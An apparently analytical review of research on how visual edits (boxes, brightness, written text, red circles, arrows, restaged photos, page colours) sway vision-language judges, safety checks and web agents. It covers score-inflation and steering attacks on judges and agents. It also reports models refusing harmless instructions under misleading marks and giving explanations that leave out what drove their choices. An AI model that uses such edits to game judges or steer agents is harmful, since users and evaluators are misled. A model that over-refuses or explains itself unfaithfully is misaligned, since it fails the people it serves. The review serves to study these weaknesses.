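A VLM that judges generated images often gives only a score for how well each picture matches its prompt, with no explanation to inspect. Some developers ask for more than one score. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), GPT-5.4 gives each picture two scores from 0 to 10, one for structural faults such as wrong anatomy and one for how well it satisfies the prompt.

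When a model scores images, an attack succeeds if the edited picture scores higher than the original without matching the instruction any better. The attacker has no wrong answer b to aim for. A generator that added such edits to its output would rise in a ranking, and one trained on the scores could learn to make the edits by itself.

### Eight ways to raise a score

To get pictures of varied quality, Hwang and colleagues changed some of the instructions before giving them to DALL-E 3. The original might ask for three flamingos in a meadow, and the changed version for four in a rainforest. The judges scored the picture against the original instruction. The resulting dataset, FRAME, has 100 pictures each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Human annotators scored how well the pictures matched the instructions from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.57. Eight VLMs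 scored the pictures from 0.0 to 5.0, before and after editing.

Four of the eight edits are emphasis edits:

- drawing boxes around the key objects
- changing the brightness
- gamma correction, which mainly lightens or darkens the mid-tones
- adding a black border

Three others add content by writing the phrase "Reference Image", one keyword such as "Cat", or the whole instruction on the picture. The last, a beauty filter, alters the faces themselves.

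Brightness is a borderline case between emphasis and content. It can't change how many flamingos there are, but the judges were also prompted to consider the picture's quality, and a brighter picture may really be better. *WeGenBench* (2026) has its judge compare lighting, colour and composition directly, so for that judge a change of lighting is a change of content.

### Which edits worked

The table shows the change in average score, in points out of 5. It leaves out the outdoor scenes, which had no objects to box.

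| Judge | Unedited score | Boxes | Brightness | Black border | Keyword | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.56 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.37 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01 | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.19 | +0.47 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.36 | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
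| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.96 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 2.95 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.75 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.88 |

Writing the instruction on the picture had the largest effect overall, raising scores by 0.41 points on average, compared with 0.15 for boxes, the most effective emphasis edit. The written instruction also had the largest effect on the four open-weight judges, but for all four GPT judges an emphasis edit had the largest effect.

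Gamma correction added less than 0.1 points to the scores given by every judge. "Reference Image" had a similarly small effect except on LLaVA-1.5, where it added 0.20 points. Hwang and colleagues tested the beauty filter only on the pictures of people, where it raised the scores given by four judges and lowered those given by the other four.

The small gains should be treated with caution because Hwang and colleagues tried 16 strengths of brightness and gamma, seven border widths and five text positions on the same pictures, then reported whichever setting raised the score most for each judge and type of picture. If chance alone moves an average by about 0.05 points from one setting to the next, the best of 16 independent settings will typically score about 0.09 points higher even if brightness has no real effect, and 0.09 is the average brightness gain in the table. In 6 of 40 cases the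 best "brightness" setting darkened the picture, which also suggests that much of the gain is noise.

The boxes had no such advantage, because one of the researchers drew them by hand only once. The large gains with boxes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are therefore the best evidence in the experiment that emphasis alone can raise a score.

Hwang and colleagues mostly report score changes as percentages, which exaggerate changes to low scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gained almost the same number of points across the four types of picture, but percentages make GPT-4o look far more vulnerable on boxed indoor scenes, where its score rose by 80% and GPT-4o-mini's by 14%.

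### Did the boxes fool the judge or help it?

The boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes by 80%, from 1.14 to 2.05. Human annotators' scores for the same scenes averaged 2.48. The two scales don't line up exactly, but the boxes seem to have moved GPT-4o closer to the human scores. They may have helped it find objects it had been overlooking in crowded rooms, much as red circles helped CLIP find a bird's wing. On illustrations, the boxes added only 0.07 points.

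Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the judges' scores with the human ones, so it isn't clear whether the boxes made GPT-4o less accurate. If the boxes only help GPT-4o identify objects, they should raise its scores for pictures with the right objects and lower them for pictures with errors, such as four flamingos instead of three. If GPT-4o treats a box as a sign that the object is correct, its scores should rise for both kinds of picture. FRAME already includes the human scores needed for this comparison. Another useful control would be to draw boxes around objects that the instruction didn't mention.

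### Warnings and combined edits

Hwang and colleagues also tried one prompt that told the judge to ignore superficial changes and another that asked it to reason step by step before scoring. The table shows average scores from GPT-4.1-mini for the same four types of picture.

| Prompt | Unedited | Black border | Full instruction | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
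| Told to disregard superficial changes | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Told to reason step by step | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.79 |

The warning hardly changed the effect of any edit. The border added 0.14 points with the standard prompt and 0.13 with reasoning. Its percentage gain fell from 10.4% to 7.4%, mainly because the unedited pictures also scored higher with reasoning.

GPT-4.1-mini was also poorly suited to this test because boxes had no effect on it to begin with. The results therefore can't show whether a warning would protect GPT-4o, the judge that boxes affected most.

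Combining two edits added little. For each type of picture, the best pair of edits beat the best single edit by 0.01 to 0.08 points, and there were more pairs than single edits to choose from. All five best pairs included added text. Hwang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini choose between two pictures made from the same instruction. Adding the instruction to one of the pictures reversed which set of pictures won in four of the five categories, but they didn't try an emphasis edit in that format.

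### Newer judges

No published study seems to have repeated the box experiment on newer judges. The closest is by Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, who tested 26 models on a related task, scoring a written answer to a question about an image from 1 to 10. One of their tests alters the image in ways that preserve its meaning and measures how stable the score is:

stability = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

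Here y is the score with the original image and ŷ is the score with the altered one. A drop from 8 to 7 gives a stability of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Average stability over the test items was 0.889 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.867 for GPT-5.1 and 0.842 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 0.887, so newer judges don't appear to be more stable.

This measure treats a fall and a rise in score alike, so it can't show whether an edit inflates scores. It also includes ordinary randomness. GPT-5.1's scores had a variance of 0.6 between repeated runs, which could make two scores for the same item differ by nearly a point even if the image is unchanged. The result for LLaVA-Critic-72B is clearer because its scores barely varied between runs. Its stability was still 0.931, so the altered images probably did move its scores a little.

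Text written on the image affected most judges less than the visual changes did, the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues found with their open-weight models. The text in this test repeated the question or its keywords, which gives a judge little basis for rating an answer higher.

### Improving a photograph over several rounds

Scores can miss a preference that shows up when a model has to choose. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, studied choices between photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, with 100 photographs for each task. They assume that a model acts as if each image x had a utility U(x), and that the chance of choosing image a over image b depends on the difference:

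P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

If two photographs have equal utility, the model chooses each 50% of the time, and if one's utility is higher by 1, the model chooses it 73% of the time. Nobody can observe U directly, but if an edit makes the model choose a photograph more often, the edit must have raised that photograph's U.

To find such edits, they used an image generator, Google's Nano Banana. The first edit simply asks it to make the product more appealing and keep the product itself unchanged. The method that did best overall then works in rounds:

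1. Three judges, all Gemini 3 Flash with different prompts, compare two edited versions of the same photograph. Each judge sees them in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same version twice.
2. The judges describe what would have made them choose the losing version.
3. A language model turns this feedback into three new editing instructions, and the generator makes a picture from each.
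4. The best of the three replaces the loser, and the next round begins.

The process stops when the votes are nearly even, after 17 rounds on average. Nine VLMs then chose between photographs of different items, such as the original photograph of one house and an edited photograph of another. The table shows what percentage of the time they picked each kind of photograph, along with the choices of 64 people who did a similar test.

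| Who chose | Original | First edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B (largest shift) | 22 | 57 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 53 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 (smallest shift) | 33 | 57 | 67 |
| Average of the nine VLMs | 28 | 55 | 70 |
| People | 29 | 59 | 66 |

Gemini 3 Flash guided the editing, but the other eight models also shifted by 35 to 51 points, so the effect isn't limited to one model. About two thirds of the average shift came from the first edit, before any judge had given feedback. A seller could therefore get most of the benefit with a single request to an image generator.

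People shifted nearly as much as the models did, by 37 points compared with 42, so it is hard to call the effect a flaw of VLMs in particular. Much of it may be ordinary marketing that works on both people and models. For people, the difference between the first edit and the final version was not statistically significant.

### When staging changes the facts

The edits went well beyond emphasis. Cherep and colleagues had a language model summarise how the final photographs differed from the originals. Houses gained pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and lost their power lines. Hotels gained marble tables and chandeliers and, in one version of the method, floor-to-ceiling windows with skyline views. Some products were shown open, with cash and credit cards inside.

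These changes followed from the instructions for proposing edits, which required the language model to avoid "small superficial adjustments" and, for hotels, explicitly allowed it to change the amenities. Only the underlying item, such as the structure of the house, had to stay the same.

To check that the items were still recognisable, Cherep and colleagues asked people to match the final photographs to the originals. Both raters got the match wrong in only 11 of 400 cases, 10 of which were photographs of people. But a house can still be recognisable after an edit adds a pool it doesn't have. They acknowledge that some of the added amenities could make choosing the edited photograph rational.

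For the question "Which of these would you recommend?", the edits sort roughly like this:

| Edit | Emphasis or content |
|---|---|
| Warmer light on a house or hotel room | Emphasis, unless the buyer cares about how much daylight it gets |
| A kitchen or garden behind a product | Emphasis, unless it suggests a size, use or accessory that the product doesn't have |
| A closer crop | Emphasis, unless it cuts out something relevant |
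| Power lines removed from the view | Content |
| A pool, chandelier or skyline added | Content |

The suits that the generator put on job candidates don't fit well in either category. Clothes don't determine who would do the job better, but besides making a candidate stand out, a suit suggests something about the person that the original photograph did not.

The large shifts in choice rates can't be read as the effect of emphasis, because each final photograph combines changes in lighting and composition with new objects. If an edit adds a pool and the model recommends the house because of it, the model is answering correctly from false evidence. Cherep and colleagues also applied the recurring changes in a single edit, without the rounds of feedback. On new photographs, this beat the first edit in three of the four tasks. But the single edit used the whole list of changes for each task,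 and the list for houses included both evening light and a pool. Running the same test with only the lighting changes would show how much emphasis contributes.

There is some evidence on brightness and composition without added objects, but it is observational. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) had VLMs judge 562 image-message pairs that people had clearly rated as persuasive or unpersuasive. They estimated the saliency of each part of the image with a program that predicts where people look. The share of saliency near the centre was 2.7 percentage points higher in images that people found persuasive than in the others. When images were grouped by the models' judgments instead, the difference was 3.3 points for GPT-5, 6.2 for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.0 for Gemma 3. Overall brightness made almost no difference to people or models.

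The two smaller models may therefore give a prominent central subject more weight than people do. But Park and Kim didn't edit any images, and a picture with a prominent central subject may also show the point of the message more clearly. Moving the same subject off-centre would separate these two explanations.

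## Circles and arrows that signal danger or disease

A red circle in a photo of a kitchen or an arrow on a medical scan suggests that the spot matters and that something is wrong there, whereas a box around a flamingo suggests at most that the flamingo matters. If nothing is wrong at the marked spot, the circle or arrow is a false hint about the danger or disease the model has to judge.

### The same instruction in two rooms

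Hinojosa and colleagues tested such marks with household-robot instructions that are harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, putting the items from a counter into a glass jar is fine if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are laundry detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children.

Hinojosa and colleagues took 67 instructions from an existing benchmark, MSSBench. Each came with a safe and an unsafe image, mostly simulator pictures with little visual detail. They added 60 instructions of their own, the SAVeS dataset, with more realistic images from an image generator. They drew coloured circles over the objects that mattered and changed nothing else in the scenes, so the right decision stayed the same.

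GPT-5 then sorted the models' replies, which gave three measures:

- how often the model refuses in unsafe scenes
- how often it refuses in unsafe scenes and names the real hazard
- how often it refuses in safe scenes (false refusals)

A refusal that cites an imagined hazard or gives no reason counts towards the first measure but not the second. The table shows the percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B on the MSSBench scenes.

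| Circles | Refuses, unsafe scenes | Names the real hazard | Refuses, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| White | 41.8 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Green | 49.3 | 14.9 | 29.9 |
| Orange | 47.8 | 28.4 | 34.3 |
| Yellow | 53.7 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| Red | 73.1 | 28.4 | 38.8 |

With red circles instead of white ones, the model refused 21 more of the 67 dangerous instructions but named the real hazard in only 6 more. It also refused 16 more of the 67 harmless instructions. Red circles therefore increased refusals far more than they helped the model identify hazards. In dangerous scenes with red circles, the model gave a wrong reason or none for 30 of its 49 refusals.

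The model could recognise more of these hazards. When Hinojosa and colleagues gave it only a crop around the relevant object, it refused 31 dangerous instructions and named the real hazard in 23 of them. It refused only 3 harmless instructions.

The paper describes white circles as "cloaking" a hazard. In one example, a red circle led the model to detect a knife inside a microwave and refuse. With a white circle, the model treated the mark as a harmless annotation and went ahead. But the figures show cloaking only when white circles are compared with red ones. Compared with no circles, white circles raised refusals in dangerous scenes from 23 to 28.

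### What the prompt adds

The red-circle result comes from a prompt that told the model to focus on red circles. Hinojosa and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on this wording.

| Circles | Prompt | Refuses, unsafe scenes | Names the real hazard | Refuses, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Focus on red circles | 73.1 | 28.4 | 38.8 |
| Red | Focus on any circle | 46.3 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
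| White | Focus on red circles | 26.9 | 6.0 | 10.4 |

The model did worse with white circles and the red-circle prompt than with no circles and the ordinary safety prompt. Perhaps it treated the absence of a red circle as a sign of safety.

The 41.8% for white circles in the earlier table must come from a different prompt. If that prompt referred to any circle, the fair comparison is with the 46.3% for red circles, a gap of only 3 scenes. If it named white circles, the 31-point difference may be due partly to the word "red" in the text and partly to the red on the image.

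This matters because an attacker who can alter an image often can't alter the prompt. In a separate comparison, the circles raised the model's refusals in dangerous scenes from 34.3% to 53.7%, even though the ordinary safety prompt didn't mention them. False refusals fell slightly, from 14.9% to 10.4%.

The same comparison also makes the rate of false refusals with red circles less certain. When the prompt told the model to focus on the circles, it refused 74.6% of the dangerous instructions, almost the same as for red in the first table. But it refused only 16.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 38.8% in the first table. The cause of this difference, 15 scenes out of 67, isn't clear.

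### Other models and misplaced circles

The gap between red and white was largest for Qwen3-VL-8B on MSSBench. The next table gives the percentage of dangerous instructions that each open-weight model refused.

| Model | MSSBench, red | MSSBench, white | SAVeS, red | SAVeS, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1 | 41.8 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.2 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 53.7 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
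| LLaVA-13B | 94.0 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 88.3 |

LLaVA-13B's answers could change little because it refused nearly everything, including over 90% of the harmless MSSBench instructions with either circle colour. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap was probably smaller on SAVeS because the hazards there are easier to recognise. Without circles, the model named the real hazard in 41.7% of the SAVeS scenes, compared with 10.4% on MSSBench. This fits the idea that marks have the most effect where a model is unsure.

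Hinojosa and colleagues also tested four commercial models. The table shows the change on MSSBench, in percentage points, when they added circles and a prompt to focus on the circles.

| Model | Refuses, unsafe scenes | Names the real hazard | Refuses, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +19.4 | +25.3 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | +31.3 | +26.8 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +25.4 | +28.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +34.3 | +1.4 | +28.4 |

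The finding that a red circle raises caution without understanding holds for only some models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the circles improved understanding at least as much as caution. Claude, like Qwen3-VL-8B, became more cautious with little gain in understanding, but the prompt seems to be responsible. When the prompt didn't mention the circles, Claude refused the same number of dangerous instructions as it did without them, and it named the real hazard in 20.9% of scenes, up from 9.0%. When the prompt drew attention to the circles, Claude refused 61.2% of the instructions but named the hazard in only 10.4% of scenes.

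All these circles were meant to mark the relevant objects. Hinojosa and colleagues also placed red circles at random, which comes close to the neutral-mark control that many of the other experiments lack. With random circles, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 95.5% of the dangerous instructions and 79.1% of the harmless ones on MSSBench. It named the real hazard in 10.4% of scenes, the same rate as with no circles. The model therefore didn't need a circle on a hazard to refuse.

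On SAVeS, though, random red circles made the same model refuse slightly less often than with no circles. A typographic attack, a sticker with the word "DANGER", was far more reliable there. It raised false refusals from 20.0% to 73.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 23.3% to 91.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The automated attacker, which marks irrelevant objects as dangerous and the relevant one as neutral, made both Qwen models refuse most instructions whether or not the scene was safe. An attack like this could stop a robot from doing its work. The attack was also meant to make the models overlook real dangers. They still refused most of the dangerous instructions, but in two of the three tests they named the real hazard less often than without circles.

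### Arrows that models ignored

Researchers have measured how much a correctly placed mark helps on medical images and what happens when text contradicts the mark. The evidence that marks alone can mislead a model consists of single examples.

In 2024, the concern was that models couldn't use such marks at all. In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of radiology images that look different to a doctor but that a medical image encoder represents as nearly the same. Each pair shares a two-option question, with a different right answer for each image. GPT-4o answered correctly for both images in 18.75% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

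Some of the images already contained arrows pointing at the abnormality, but Sepehri and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from them. The commercial models answered correctly for one image that also had the answer written on it. This is weak evidence that models ignore arrows in general, because the researchers give no figures for the images with arrows and chose the pairs for being hard to tell apart.

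### A model trained to follow marks

One response was to train models to use marks. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts*, built a system that adds them automatically:

1. A language model reads the question and picks out the organ or disease to look for.
2. A detector finds that organ or disease in the image.
3. Software draws a rectangle, ellipse or scribble around the area.
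4. A prompt tells the VLM to pay attention to the marked area.

Fine-tuning on marked images raised accuracy on the closed questions in SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, from 87.2% to 92.9%. On PMC-VQA, which takes its images from research papers, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.3%. When Zhu and colleagues removed 80% of the marks from the test images, accuracy was still 89.5% on SLAKE's closed questions and barely changed on PMC-VQA. Evidently, few of the model's answers depended on the marks.

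Removing a mark is a much milder test than putting it in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues found cases in which a mark did mislead their model:

- A mark on a normal image drew a "yes" to the question of whether there was an abnormality.
- The abnormality was in the left lobe, the mark was on the right lobe, and the model answered "right".
- Asked how many kidneys an image showed, the model gave the number of marks.

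These cases show that a misplaced mark can accompany a wrong answer, but they come from an error analysis that gives one example of each kind and no rates. The "yes" is especially hard to interpret because a model that tends to say "yes" might have done so without the mark. The model was also trained and prompted to follow marks, so a general-purpose VLM might behave differently.

There is still a good reason to expect the "yes". People seldom draw arrows on normal scans, so in published images an arrow really is evidence of disease. By Bayes' rule,

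odds(disease | arrow) = odds(disease) × P(arrow | disease) / P(arrow | no disease)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of diseased scans and 4% of normal ones have an arrow. An arrow then multiplies the odds of disease by 10, which raises a 50% chance of disease to 91%. A model that has learned this will do well on images from journals but will be wrong when somebody draws an arrow on a normal scan. Whether it should have relied on the arrow depends on who could have drawn it.

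Training may have strengthened this link in Zhu and colleagues' system. For questions about abnormalities, the detector searches for "disease" and the software marks whatever it finds, so marks probably accompanied "yes" answers more often than "no".

### A correct outline and a false sentence

In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) measured what happens when a mark and a written claim conflict. They used 100 photographs of the retina, half with a haemorrhage (bleeding) and half with drusen (yellow deposits). They asked FundusExpert-1B, a small VLM for eye images, which of the two was present.

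A commercial detection system outlined the finding actually present in the image. Park and Park then added a sentence saying that the image suggested either the right or the wrong finding. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Input | Haemorrhage, of 50 | Drusen, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| With the outline | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| With the outline and a true sentence | 36 | 49 | 85 |
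| With the outline and a false sentence | 13 | 33 | 46 |
| The same, told to describe the lesions first | 4 | 32 | 36 |

The outline clearly helped, but the false sentence more than cancelled its benefit. Describing the lesions step by step made the results worse. Asking for visual evidence similarly failed to protect models from marks on polygons.

Park and Park call this "textual dominance", which is a little strong. The model had two possible answers and got 46 right, so its answer matched the false sentence on the other 54 images, only slightly more often than it matched the photograph and outline. They didn't test the false sentence without an outline, so the experiment can't show whether the outline reduced the sentence's effect.

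More importantly for saliency attacks, the mark was always on the right finding, and the misleading information was in the text. The model gained 17 points with a correct outline, which shows that it uses marks, but not how many points it would lose if the outline were around healthy tissue. The results also come from a single model with only 1 billion parameters.

### Marks already in exam questions

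A model can also get credit for medical knowledge when an arrow on the image helped it reach the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six sets of medical multiple-choice questions and found visible marks or overlays on 4,970 of the 13,940 images, more than a third.

Many of these marks are a legitimate part of the content, as when a question asks what the arrow points to. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find images whose marks show where the relevant finding is, although the question could be answered without them. They then had an image editor remove the mark from 200 such images and gave both versions to 16 model configurations, 10 times each.

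The table shows results for eight of them. The last column shows how often the answer was right with the mark and wrong without it, among runs in which the model's explanation used the mark.

| Model | Change in accuracy without the mark, points | Right answer lost, % |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8 |
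| Qwen3-VL-30B | −1.50 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −3.75 | 13.4 |

The largest drop is only 7 or 8 of the 200 questions. Model size doesn't predict the drop, since GPT-5.4-mini lost more than both the larger GPT-5.4 and the smaller nano version. The study had no control in which the editor altered some other part of the image, so the editing itself could account for some of the loss. But the editing can't have done much damage in general, because two models lost almost nothing.

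Models often mentioned the marks without depending on them. The two MedGemma configurations cited the mark in 41% of their explanations, yet on average they did very slightly better without it. The reverse happened with the polygons, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed marks that its explanations left out. In both cases, the explanations did not reliably show how the mark affected the answers.

The drops may be small because many of the questions hardly need the image. Across all six sets, 13 open-weight configurations averaged 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it. A mark that only helps a model find the right part of the image can't improve its answers much when it can already get most of them from the text.

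The harm from a false mark could also be larger than these figures. A true arrow can only help on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, while a misleading one does harm on questions it would otherwise get right. A fairly accurate model gets more questions right than wrong, so a misleading arrow has more answers to change.

A simple, direct test would be to ask a model whether normal scans show an abnormality, first with no mark, then with an arrow pointing at healthy tissue, and finally with the same arrow in the black border outside the body. If the model said "yes" more often only when the arrow pointed at tissue, the arrow's position would be the cause. If the arrow in the border had the same effect, its presence alone would be enough. To test whether an arrow changes where the model locates a lesion, testers could use scans with a lesion on one side and an arrow on the other.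 No one seems to have published either test on a current general-purpose VLM.

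## Page design and the choices of web agents

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a browser for a user, for example to book a hotel or buy headphones. It acts on its own answers, whereas somebody can still check a model's wrong reading of a scan. If a coloured background changes which hotel the agent clicks on, the user may end up paying for a different room.

### From a page to a click

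Agents see web pages in different ways. Some receive only the page's code, and for them a yellow background is at most a line of styling instructions. Others receive a screenshot, and some receive both. An agent that uses screenshots works in a loop:

1. Software captures the visible part of the page.
2. A VLM receives the screenshot, the task and a history of earlier steps, and writes a short thought and an action.
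3. The software carries out the action and captures the page again.

Some models click by writing pixel coordinates. For others, software first draws a numbered label on every button and link, and the model writes the number of the one to click.

Site owners control the page's design, and sellers control their photographs, which they can restage as Cherep and colleagues did. Neither needs to break into a system or compute pixel perturbations like those used in other attacks on shopping agents.

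### One restyled item on five websites

Yu and colleagues restyled pages listing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news stories on NPR. They always altered the first item in the list and made 48 versions of it. Four agents then went through each version 50 times. Three use small open-weight models: UI-TARS-7B, which was trained to operate screens, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B. The fourth is OpenAI's commercial computer-use agent, CUA.

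The agents were prompted to choose the "best" laptop, hotel or story, with no other criteria, and could scroll up and down before choosing. A run counted as a success if the agent clicked inside the restyled item's rectangle on the page. No choice was wrong, so the click rate measures a preference rather than a following rate.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent clicked the item, averaged over the five sites.

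| Version of the item | UI-TARS-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 32 | 28 | 36 |
| Most effective background colour | 36 | 61 | 77 | 50 |
| Moved to the end of the list | 11 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Choosing the best colour for each agent exaggerates the effect. Averaged over seven colours, a new background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points, which is a large effect for an edit that leaves every word and price the same. But a pink background lowered UI-TARS's rate from 26% to 18%, and one shade of purple lowered GLM's from 28% to 6%.

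The results for card size are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues report that the click rate was 12% higher for a card at 1.2 times its normal size than at 0.8 times, and 20% higher at 1.5 times. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but percentage points fit the data better. Qwen3-VL's click rate rose from 10% at the smallest size to 68% at the largest. If the 20% were relative, the average gain across the four agents would be only 4 to 7 points, so the other three must have clicked the largest card less than the smallest, by an average of at least 10 points. That would contradict the paper's description of the effect as consistent.

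Both gains also use the shrunken card as the baseline instead of the original page. For Qwen3-VL, 22 of the 58 points only make up for clicks the item lost when its card shrank. UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the original, 33% of the time compared with 26%.

A card enlarged to 1.5 times its width and height covers 2.25 times the area, so a badly aimed click is also more likely to land on it. A background colour doesn't change the size of the target, so the colour results are better evidence that emphasis attracts clicks. A useful control would be to colour the second item instead and see whether the clicks move there.

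### Which edits had no clear effect

Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, card size, position and the sharpness of the whole card matter, while font, text colour and the sharpness of the product image have only minor effects. Their significance tests support only part of this conclusion. The table gives some of the p-values, each of which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no effect.

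| Edit | p-value |
|---|---|
| Orange background | 0.0008 |
| Green background | 0.11 |
| Card at 1.2 times normal size | 0.12 |
| Card at 1.5 times normal size | 0.08 |
| Purple text | 0.001 |
| Blue text | 0.33 |
| Roboto font | 0.02 |
| Times font | 0.15 |
| Item moved to the end of the list | 0.0003 |
| Whole card slightly blurred | 0.0002 |
| Product image slightly blurred | 0.21 |

Card size is listed as a strong influence, but neither enlarged card has a significant effect at the usual threshold of 0.05, while purple text easily does even though text colour is listed as minor. With 52 tests, two or three should fall below 0.05 by chance. After a strict correction for multiple testing, only the orange background, the move to the end of the list and the slight blur of the whole card would remain significant.

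A design change can have a small effect on average but a large one on a particular agent, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel. Changing the item's font to Arial raised GLM's click rate from 28% to 56% but cut Qwen3-VL's from 32% to 10%. A site owner who knew which agent was visiting could use these effects.

Blurring the product image had no significant effect at any of the four strengths tested, except again on Qwen3-VL, whose click rate fell to 6% after the slightest blur. Its rate fell less with stronger blurs, which is odd if image sharpness was the cause. Blurring the whole card reduced clicks much more, with CUA's rate falling from 36% to between 2% and 6%. Blurring the whole card also hides the name and price, so it is closer to deleting content than to de-emphasising it.

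Moving the item to the end of the list has a similar problem, because it may keep the agent from seeing the item at all rather than just reduce its emphasis. CUA's written reasoning mentioned the item in 65% of runs when it was at the top and in 15% when it was at the end. In many runs, CUA may have chosen something else before scrolling that far.

Yu and colleagues take the mention rates as evidence that agents click prominent items more because they notice them more, but GLM's results don't fit that. With a green background, GLM clicked the item in 77% of runs but mentioned it in only 40%, slightly less often than on the original page. So in at least 37% of runs, it clicked an item it hadn't mentioned in its reasoning, even though the prompt told it to begin by listing every item on the screen. This is another case in which the edit couldn't be detected from the model's explanation.

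### A preselected product and a popular one

In Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, the models are newer and the design is simpler. The researchers built an online grocery shop with two products in each of six categories, such as two kinds of tomatoes, and told agents to pick the one they preferred. There were three versions of the shop:

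- a neutral version
- one in which the page had already selected a product in each category (the default)
- one with a notice that a product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category (the endorsement)

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 21,600 choices, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The table shows the estimated percentage of choices that went to the target product.

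| Version of the shop | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50 | about 50 |
| Default | 92 | 86 |
| Endorsement | 96 | 98 |

The control rate is 50% by design. In every version, half of the agents had one product as their target and half had the other, so any preference between the two products cancels out. This makes the increases convincing, but the control rate doesn't show that the agents were indifferent, because it would be 50% even if they all preferred the same tomatoes.

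The endorsement adds content, because it makes a claim about the product that the neutral page doesn't. Customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one bag of pasta to another, so an agent that follows the notice makes a mistake only if the notice is false. It is therefore not surprising that reasoning didn't weaken the effect.

The default is closer to an emphasis edit. It marks one product on the screen without adding facts about either, much like the filled bubble on an exam question. But it also changes what happens if the agent does nothing, so an agent that keeps the preselected tomatoes may be following the mark or just saving itself a click. Highlighting a product without selecting it would separate these explanations, but Halimeh and colleagues didn't test that. Their agents could read the page's structure as well as its pixels, so the effect may not have been visual.

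With high reasoning, the average rate at which models kept the default fell from 92% to 86%, but the drop varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any effect on it. GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 92% to 90%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly every default in both settings. About two thirds of the total drop across the six models came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so reasoning can't be expected to protect agents against defaults in general.

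Pop-ups and deceptive page designs steer agents too, but most of them add or hide something. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested designs such as pre-ticked premium shipping and hard-to-find cancellation buttons. On the paper's generated tasks, these designs worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. One category, misdirection, worked 47% to 66% of the time. It includes contrasting colours and unequal button sizes, but also guilt-inducing wording and trick questions, so the contribution of colour and size is unknown.

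### When price and ratings don't decide

A coloured background could affect an agent's choice between similar hotels, but it might not if the highlighted hotel were clearly worse. In that case, a site owner could use emphasis to steer agents between similar offers but not towards a clearly worse one.

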